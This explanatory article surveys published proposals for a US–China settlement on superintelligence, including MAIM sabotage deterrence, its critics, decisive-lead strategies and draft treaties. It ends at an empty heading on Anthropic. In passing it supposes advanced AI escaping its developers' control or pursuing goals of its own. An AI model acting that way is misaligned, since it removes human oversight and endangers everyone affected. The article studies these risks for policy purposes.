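# Published proposals for a United States–China settlement on superintelligence

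## What a settlement would have to decide

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many AI companies say they aim to build it, and most frontier AI work happens in the United States and China. Since 2023, researchers, strategists and AI companies have published plans for how the two states might avoid, win or end a race to build it. A settlement here means a tacit or written arrangement between the two governments that determines who may build superintelligence, when, and on what terms. Some of the plans are full draft treaties, while others are closer to a standoff that both sides come to accept.

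### Five terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary a little. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) omits the "nearly". A chess program can beat every grandmaster but do nothing else, whereas a superintelligence would outperform the best chemists at chemistry, the best generals at planning a campaign and the best AI researchers at AI research.

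That last ability gives rise to the intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all of the research that produces the next generation of AI systems, which then do the same for the generation after. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. On paper, the copies would do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. Their argument holds with a much smaller gain, since even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A recursion that speeds up sharply is called an "intelligence explosion". In November 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033.

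A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could not resist the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues use "strategic monopoly" for much the same thing, and they separate it from a lesser "subnuclear dominance". A cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's power grid belongs to the lesser kind, because the rival's submarines can still fire. But if AI exposed submarines by making the oceans transparent and tracked every mobile launcher on land, and missile defences could stop whatever was left, retaliation would fail and the rival would have little left to bargain with. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this position to that of the Aztecs facing the Conquistadors. They argue that superintelligence would speed up all military research at once, but they do not demonstrate that it would deliver such weapons. For a settlement, it may hardly matter whether the advantage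 is attainable, as long as each government thinks the other might attain it.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. Analysts measure it in operations (FLOP) or in H100-equivalents, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. One chip would therefore need about three hundred years to train the model, and four thousand chips would need about a month. People who draft treaties favor limits on compute because that many chips require a building, a power supply and a seller, which makes them easier to control than ideas that can be sent by email.

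Verification is how each side checks that the other keeps its promises. If Chinese officials declared that a data centre in Guizhou only runs existing models for customers, American officials might want a chip count, power consumption records, a right to inspect at short notice, and a way to tell from the chips' activity whether anyone is training a new model. Chinese officials would want the same for a data centre in Texas.

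### Two fears and no trust

Suppose an American company, backed by its government, begins a recursion. Chinese leaders then have two reasons for alarm. If the project succeeds, the United States may gain a decisive advantage and be able to dictate terms to China. Or the developers may lose control of what they have built, and nothing would confine the damage to the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's success and its failure both threaten a state's survival. American leaders have the same two reasons to worry about a Chinese project.

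Nobody has measured how likely the second outcome is, so the available estimates are opinions, some of them well informed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, and they consider even a 10% chance unacceptable.

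Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the tolerable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race for superintelligence would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of it if they saw defeat by a rival as the worst possible outcome. The fear of being dominated also makes governments hurry, which makes an accident more likely.

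The two fears also call for different remedies, which explains much of the disagreement between the proposals. A government that mainly fears domination could be satisfied with parity, meaning either equal access to the system or a guarantee that nobody gets it first. Parity does little to prevent loss of control. If two evenly matched projects are both rushing, either could cause an accident, and an international laboratory can lose control of its system as thoroughly as a national one. A government more worried about loss of control should want the dangerous work to stop everywhere, including in its own laboratories.

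A settlement would also have to decide whether to rely on promises or on verification. Armed forces want some of the capabilities that a halt would forbid, such as hacking and autonomous operation. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a voluntary moratorium would collapse, since each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They also argued in March 2025 that nobody had the verification mechanisms needed to enforce a treaty. Scher and colleagues also assume mistrust, but they propose building the agreement around checks, some of which the American and Chinese governments would run independently, and they think the checks could work.

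Even good inspections might not be enough. If each government prefers that both stop, it only needs to see that the other has stopped. If one would rather win than stop, inspection only lets its rival detect the cheating, so the agreement must also make cheating fail or leave the cheater worse off.

### The four questions

Anyone who proposes a settlement has to answer four questions: what the two governments would ban or share, how they would detect a breach, what would happen to a violator, and when they must make the deal.

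The proposals differ widely on what to forbid. Scher and colleagues would ban every new training run above 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of what was used to train DeepSeek-R1, and would also restrict research. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave much of AI development alone and deter only bids for dominance. Under proposals for a joint project, the participants would share the work and usually give up their separate efforts.

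A settlement would have to limit something observable that comes before superintelligence, because by the time anyone could confirm that superintelligence existed, the deal would already have failed. Training compute can be counted, but a fixed limit on it becomes less strict as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Scher and colleagues concede that by the time their agreement took effect, a model trained at their limit might be much more capable than one trained at that scale in 2025, and they would let the parties revise the number. A ban on intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research, would come closer to what people fear. But this can happen gradually, inside a company's own servers, and the parties would have to agree on how much automation counts as recursion.

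Detection is mostly about finding covert projects, meaning AI development that one side hides from the other in breach of the agreement. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Scher and colleagues propose that the parties trace chips through the supply chain, monitor power consumption, inspect suspect sites and draw on intelligence agencies. Research is harder to detect because a better algorithm may begin with a few people and a whiteboard, so here the proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

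A settlement would have to decide how to respond to a violation, and here the treaty and deterrence proposals are fairly close. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans, followed by disruption of the forbidden project "if needed". Hendrycks and colleagues, whose threats range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, say that states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. Under either approach, the response has to take effect within the breakout time, which is how long a state that breaks the agreement would need to reach a dangerous capability. Sanctions that take two years to hurt would not stop a state that needs only six months. The dangerous project might also be in a country that never signed. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pact between the United States and China alone, without global enforcement, would hold only until the next closest developer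 caught up, probably within a couple of years.

The proposals disagree sharply on the last question, timing. Scher and colleagues want the agreement early, before AI systems can automate AI research and while chips are still few enough to track, though they admit that the political will does not yet exist. Anyone who hopes to bargain from a lead has a reason to wait, because the lead is their leverage. Governments may also become more willing as the danger becomes more visible. The two governments may well be most willing to sign when compliance has become much harder to check.

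### The six kinds of proposal

- Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) describe a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction or MAIM, in which a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei argued separately in 2024 that the United States and its allies should race ahead, slow China down and offer terms from a position of strength.
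- A joint international project, which Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Miles Brundage in 2024, would remove the race by having states build advanced AI together.
- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.
- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote US–China treaties into two scenarios, *AI 2027* (April 2025) and *AI 2040* (July 2026), and in the second it recommends a verified slowdown under the name Plan A.
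- Small practical agreements are the one kind that the two governments have begun to try, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined some in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026): an exchange of methods for testing models, and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

These proposals overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency into data centres to keep the standoff they describe stable, and Scher and colleagues include a staged path that starts from present conditions and builds up to the full treaty.

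### "Super intelligence" in official texts

Readers following this subject could misread American official documents from the autumn of 2026 onward, because these use "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the new term takes over the definition in existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans have set. This definition would include a program that recommends films. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, also concludes that the order changes the terminology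 but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

Officials use "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, not just a machine that surpasses the best human minds. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts an example. When a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the United States in November, a reporter asked the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be to blame. Mullin replied that "we call it 'SI' around here".

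The same substitution occurs in the diplomacy. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call the technology SI. The State Council continued to call it AI. Press reports can add to the confusion, since The Straits Times spelled the subject of the talks as one word, "superintelligence".

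Calling official talks an "SI dialogue" therefore does not make them a negotiation about superintelligence. The agenda is a better guide to what they cover. Bessent expected the two sides to discuss testing models before release, warnings about incidents and ways to keep human judgment in command. These subjects are substantive, but agreeing on them would not settle who may build superintelligence or when. The official meaning of the new term may still change, because Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

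## Deterrence through threatened sabotage

Two states can restrain each other without signing an agreement if each knows that the other would sabotage a project it found too dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the United States and China are already drifting into that position and should make it safer. They published their plan in March 2025, and critics responded within weeks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They named the position Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared attack because the other would still have had enough nuclear weapons left to destroy it.

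### The plan

The argument has four premises:

1. A state that alone possesses superintelligence threatens the survival of its rivals, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it.
2. The rivals will notice. Their intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects, and a serious attempt at superintelligence needs enormous data centres.
3. The rivals can disable the project before its completion.
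4. Every government knows this, so a state that considers a bid for dominance expects to lose the project, and holds back.

The ways of disabling a project form an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities, which could include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical strikes as a last resort. Escalating in steps gives the other side chances to back down, and each further step shows that the attacker is serious.

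Without safeguards, an intelligence agency in such a standoff might mistake a data centre that runs a shopping assistant for a secret weapons project, or the victim of a cyberattack might take it for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate and which projects would alarm them. They also propose keeping AI chips away from smugglers and rogue regimes, building large data centres far from cities, and inspecting sites, perhaps with AI systems that would report only whether a site complies.

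They also propose that governments leave their AI projects exposed to attack. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's missiles. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles would have less to fear from striking first, so both sides agreed to remain vulnerable to make a first strike less likely. By the same reasoning, a state that buried its data centres under a mountain would look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance, and rivals might attack during construction. The treaty is a mixed precedent, since the United States left it in 2002 because it wanted missile defences.

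Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to be temporary. They hope it will give several states enough time to supervise a slow intelligence recursion together, with little tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. They prefer this to a voluntary halt or a crash national programme, which they expect would provoke sabotage.

Readers have disagreed about whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three authors expected MAIM to become the default, but also described what the US government must make clear to its rivals for it to work. It is both, because they predict that states will threaten each other's projects and recommend making the threats orderly.

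Deterrence could fail even if the forecast is right. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis, who later helped Scher draft the treaty, checks the plan against the general theory of deterrence. He lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. Three concern the red line, the limit whose crossing would bring a response: nobody can take the forbidden action without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and the two sides can communicate clearly about where it lies. The threatening state must also have both the means and the will to carry out its threat. Finally, the threatened harm must exceed what the offender would gain, and the offender's leaders must care about what they stand to gain and lose. Abecassis gives the example of American deterrence over Taiwan. Washington is deliberately vague about how it would respond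 to an invasion, but an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would be hard to mistake for anything else.

### What sole possession would be worth

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead to dominate. They estimate that China is about six months behind the United States and that progress is slow enough for rivals to adapt to it. They also think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one, and that a state without superintelligence could harden its nuclear forces enough to keep a working deterrent.

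Hendrycks replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), written with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety. They accept that the two countries are only months apart but argue that a recursion would make a lead of a few months matter more. If AI research ran ten times faster, a leader with a six-month head start would make five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before its rival reached the starting point. A commenter defending the plan below Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that theft also supports the case for MAIM, because stealing a model narrows the gap just as wrecking one does.

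Five years of extra progress may still not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), believes that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an attack disabling most of an arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready for launch.

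A different doubt comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to progress very unevenly and in many small steps rather than in a single leap. AI might transform programming years before it does much for biology, and even a brilliant discovery has to go through trials and then be manufactured. On this view, there is no single moment when one state could impose its will on the other.

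I don't see how to settle this by reasoning alone, and nobody has tested it. But the premise is about what governments fear, and they can fear things that would never have happened.

Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, but uses this point to argue against MAIM. He observes that neither government yet behaves as if a decisive moment were close, and that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence at all. He still gives a 70% chance that China would come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

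If rivals threaten sabotage out of fear, the leading country could try to reduce that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their existence even if it had AI powerful enough to overwhelm them. Rivals would not need to be certain, because a little more confidence might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. But a promise made before victory has to bind the winner afterwards, when outside pressure no longer works. Delaney mentions the option of training the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts that Washington would accept so strong a constraint. Hendrycks and Khoja think that Russia, for one, would not be reassured by American promises.

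### Noticing in time

Officials would also have to understand the significance of a rival's AI work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard training an AI model as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, and that leaders would need great confidence before reversing those views. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies do not need a theory of superintelligence to spy on a rival's laboratories, which is their job even when tensions are low. They add that norms can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

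Watching a project is easier than judging how close it is to success. Jason Ross Arnold bases his critique on this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Outsiders can best observe chips, compute and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. China's DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and spread across many laboratories, and both governments to hide what they can and perhaps plant false reports. Even successful spying causes trouble, because copying a rival's plans to judge the danger is also theft of those plans.

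A state can overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress, and both mistakes are dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States responds with sabotage, and China retaliates. In the opposite case, the analysts miss a new model design and China wins the race to superintelligence. Because underestimating a rival might be fatal, each side leans toward attacking early and knows that the other does too.

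Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments would have poor visibility into each other's AI projects in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but accurate information matters more under MAIM than under a policy of leaving each other alone, because governments would be acting on what they think they see.

A fast recursion would make the problem worse, since one that took only days or weeks, which Abecassis considers possible, would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. Delaney points out that MAIM requires an intermediate pace, because China would be caught unawares if progress were too fast, and if it were too slow the United States would never gain a decisive advantage that would justify an attack.

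*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI companies that agree to slow down. In the model, outsiders can observe a new capability only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheating company can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to cheat. The model covers companies, but a government with a secret laboratory would face the same temptation.

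Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but Abecassis identifies an apparent circularity in this plan. Suppose the United States threatens to sabotage a data centre in Guizhou unless China opens it to inspectors. To make that threat, the United States must already have good reason to think that something dangerous is happening there, in which case it has less need of inspectors. If it lacks such evidence, China can deny everything, and the United States does not know what to target. Abecassis sees one way out, which is to threaten something easier to find, such as other AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He calls this unprecedented and says that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail.

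A government that is only 60% sure about a site can still make a threat, and a partial inspection might raise or lower that figure. Hendrycks and Khoja describe something like this, with deterrence that relies first on each country's own spying and later on agreed verification. However, false alarms are most likely in the early stage, and the plan depends on getting through it.

Several critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war. Abecassis adds that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a company that trains a model to program better also makes it better at AI research. The company's staff cannot predict the model's abilities very well, and users can draw out more of them after training ends.

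Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do name a line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney compares this to Russian jets near NATO airspace, whose pilots are careful because they cannot be sure what would get them shot down. These examples illustrate vagueness about the response well, but everyone can see when a power grid fails, while a government trying to stop a recursion might be unsure whether one had begun.

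### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja make a strong case that AI projects are currently fragile. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against these threats would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

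The critics mostly accept that sabotage could do damage, but they doubt that it could stop a determined state. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so Abecassis expects them to recover from interference by going back to an earlier copy. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he took part in, players acting as the US and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He had yet to see a game in which sabotage, including physical strikes, halted AI development, though he admits that this is a limited sample.

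Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in an earlier essay that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr also argues that the threat of attack may encourage a state to hurry, because it can prevent the attack if it reaches superintelligence first.

Fear of retaliation might also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh that possibility, and might accept a risk of American domination later rather than risk nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same ambiguous American threat to show that vague red lines work, but if it deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on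 data centres.

Governments could also make sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore depends heavily on the middle rungs of the ladder, short of missile strikes, and better cybersecurity removes them. A company that protects its model from criminals and terrorists, as nearly everyone wants it to, also makes MAIM less stable.

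Delaney counts a Chinese attack as successful if it delays American AI development by at least six months, a modest standard. He estimates a chance of about 60% that China would attack and succeed if it did expect to be disempowered. A delay would give safety researchers more time, but it would not make the delayed system safe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world of threatened sabotage likely safer than an arms race, but warns that some country could still cause a catastrophe by building a system with goals of its own.

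### Denial, punishment and the price of stopping

Deterrence theorists distinguish two kinds of threat. Denial makes the forbidden act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would fail. Punishment inflicts harm that outweighs what the offender gains, even if the act succeeds, as economic sanctions are meant to do. Sabotaging an AI project is mainly denial, while attacking the offender's other assets would be punishment.

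Some invented numbers show how much depends on the difference. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, the status quo at 50, and a sabotaged project at 40. If p is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing is worth 100 × (1 − p) + 40 × p on average. That is more than 50 whenever p is below five sixths, so the government races unless it expects sabotage to succeed more than about 83% of the time. That threshold is hard to reach, because the other side has to notice the project, decide to act and then carry out the sabotage effectively. If each of those is 90% likely, the chance of all three is 73%.

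| What changes | Winning | Stopping | Sabotaged project | Sabotage must succeed more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial alone | 100 | 50 | 40 | 83% of the time |
| Added punishment | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Stopping costs as much as losing the project | 100 | 40 | 40 | No success rate is enough |
| A better deal for those who stop | 100 | 70 | 40 | 50% |
| A one-in-five chance that the winner loses everything | 80 | 50 | 40 | 75% |

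The third row expresses the RAND objection in numbers. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. If a government also believes that its rival will carry on regardless, stopping might be worth only 20, and racing would be the better choice even if sabotage were certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. If rivals tie their threats to the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, the racing state has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignores every warning, its rivals will know how determined it is and can consider "sober next steps", a phrase Hendrycks and Khoja do not define. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that threats might slow and reveal a race, but the original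 plan was for threats to prevent one.

Threatening punishment strengthens deterrence by lowering a rival's expected payoff, but it also makes the world more dangerous. Abecassis notes that strategists usually consider denial, when it is credible, more stable than punishment. If sabotage cannot ensure that a rival's project fails, a government that still wants to deter will drift toward threatening wider harm. He acknowledges that leaders often dislike risk and might decline a gamble even when its expected payoff is positive.

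The fourth row has had too little attention in this debate. Raising the value of stopping from 50 to 70 has exactly the same effect as a punishment that destroys everything the sabotaged state has left, without threatening anyone. Delaney suggests this might happen because a China frightened enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. The two sides would then be well on the way to an agreement, which is roughly where Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence should lead.

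### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The name MAIM invites comparison with MAD. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find AI wanting or uncertain on each:

| Nuclear deterrence | AI |
|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable red line | Progress is gradual, and no single event marks the danger |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Projects may be hidden, and outsiders may misjudge what a system can do |
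| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another state's methods and disguise the attacker |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Nobody knows whether it would survive an AI-enabled attack |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the owner can rebuild or move |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | An advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments yet think in these terms |

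Hendrycks and Khoja reject several of these tests. MAD deters an attack by threatening retaliation, whereas a state practising MAIM acts before the danger matures, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a saboteur does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and that sabotage can discourage a project even when the victim never learns who did it. They also point out that MAD has lasted even though its own assumptions have not fully matched reality.

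They are right about retaliation and attribution, but the answer has a drawback. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace held because neither side could gain from striking first, and MAIM makes a first strike the means of enforcement. The ABM Treaty fits this reading better than the one Hendrycks and colleagues give it. The treaty left cities exposed so that the missiles aimed at them would remain a threat, but it did not require either side to leave its missiles exposed. Strategists worried about vulnerable missiles because their owner might feel pressure to use them before losing them. A nearly finished superintelligence in an unprotected building could put its owner under the same pressure, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

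*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models part of the contrast between nuclear deterrence and an AI race. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of attacking. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize must exceed 1,020 when the chance of success is 50%, and 9,100 when it is 10%. As that chance approaches zero, the required prize grows without limit, and waiting is safe. In the model's AI race, waiting offers no protection, because the winner dominates everything and the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner loses control, the other side suffers too. The result undercuts the nuclear analogy, but not necessarily MAIM, in which sabotage is supposed to happen before anyone has won.

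A forum article, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, denies that MAIM leads to a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no side would want to change on its own. Whether it does depends on the payoffs. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if each government would prefer to sabotage a racing rival and would rather stop than face sabotage. The article's other objection, that uncertainty invites miscalculation, is harder to dismiss.

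RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives that reverse the advice on exposed data centres. Mazarr would have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps up in AI, improves its intelligence and hides, disperses and hardens its own systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on a resilient AI industry and on ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons, without trying to limit the pace of progress. Hendrycks and Khoja think an opaque and heavily hardened race would cause panic. If AI advances gradually, resilience looks like the calmer choice. But if AI that improves itself could produce a decisive advantage within a year, a promise not to attack would be very hard to keep, and resilience at home would not stop a rival from losing control of its system.

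Delaney estimates a probability of about 25% that threats or attacks will delay American AI development by six months or more. He gets this figure by multiplying three guesses: 70% for China fearing disempowerment, 60% for effective sabotage, and 60% for the United States deciding to back down. He acknowledges that the last affects the second, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Whether a higher probability would be desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help safety research, and how one feels about sharing the future with the Chinese government.

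### The red line in late 2026

Hendrycks proposes drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI assists people. That assistance was already substantial by October 2026, when Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle were arguably visible. They pointed to how much AI engineering depended on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision.

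Early stages fall short of the proposed line, but the companies intend to go further. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025 that most frontier AI companies were planning for a recursion. They quote OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, on what it would mean to do a decade of research in a year or a month.

An analyst in Beijing would struggle to tell how close an American laboratory was to crossing the line into a recursion. If the share of code changes needing no human help rose from one in ten to five in ten, or even nine, it would be unclear whether a recursion had begun. Code changes are also only part of research, and a company could automate most of its programming while people still chose every experiment. The analyst might also be looking at old systems, since *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes a gap between the AI that companies have released and the AI they have internally.

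Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But an earlier line would also delay any benefits from the forbidden systems, and a government would find it harder to justify attacking a data centre that had not yet trained anything dangerous.

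## Negotiating from a decisive lead

The standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe works only while neither government can get far ahead. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei each proposed that the United States and its allies should get far ahead and bargain with China once it could no longer catch up.

### What they would offer

Aschenbrenner made his case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage, even against a nuclear power, as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks,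 while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years and to offer China a settlement once it is clear that the United States would win decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese leaders would agree because they would know they had lost. The offer would also give them an alternative to a last-ditch attack on the American project.

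Amodei published his version, the "entente" strategy, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build more powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than fighting a superior foe. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

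Aschenbrenner would make China one big offer near the end, while Amodei would recruit other countries from the start and let the pressure on China build. They also seem to want different things from Beijing. The Communist Party could go on ruling China under Aschenbrenner's terms. *Machines of Loving Grace*, however, includes a plan to use AI against censorship in autocracies, which *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* treats as a way to democratise them. Chinese leaders might reasonably think Amodei's terms required them to help remove themselves from power.

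Aschenbrenner considers a treaty between equals "fanciful". He argues that arms control was stable in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a country could gain dominance through a secret crash programme. He prefers the precedent of nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power.

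That precedent fits his plan badly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 asked countries without nuclear weapons to renounce them, and the Soviet Union and China already had their own. The closer parallel is 1946, when the United States alone had the bomb and offered the Soviet Union a system of international control. The Soviets refused and tested a bomb three years later.

### Anthropic's version in 2026

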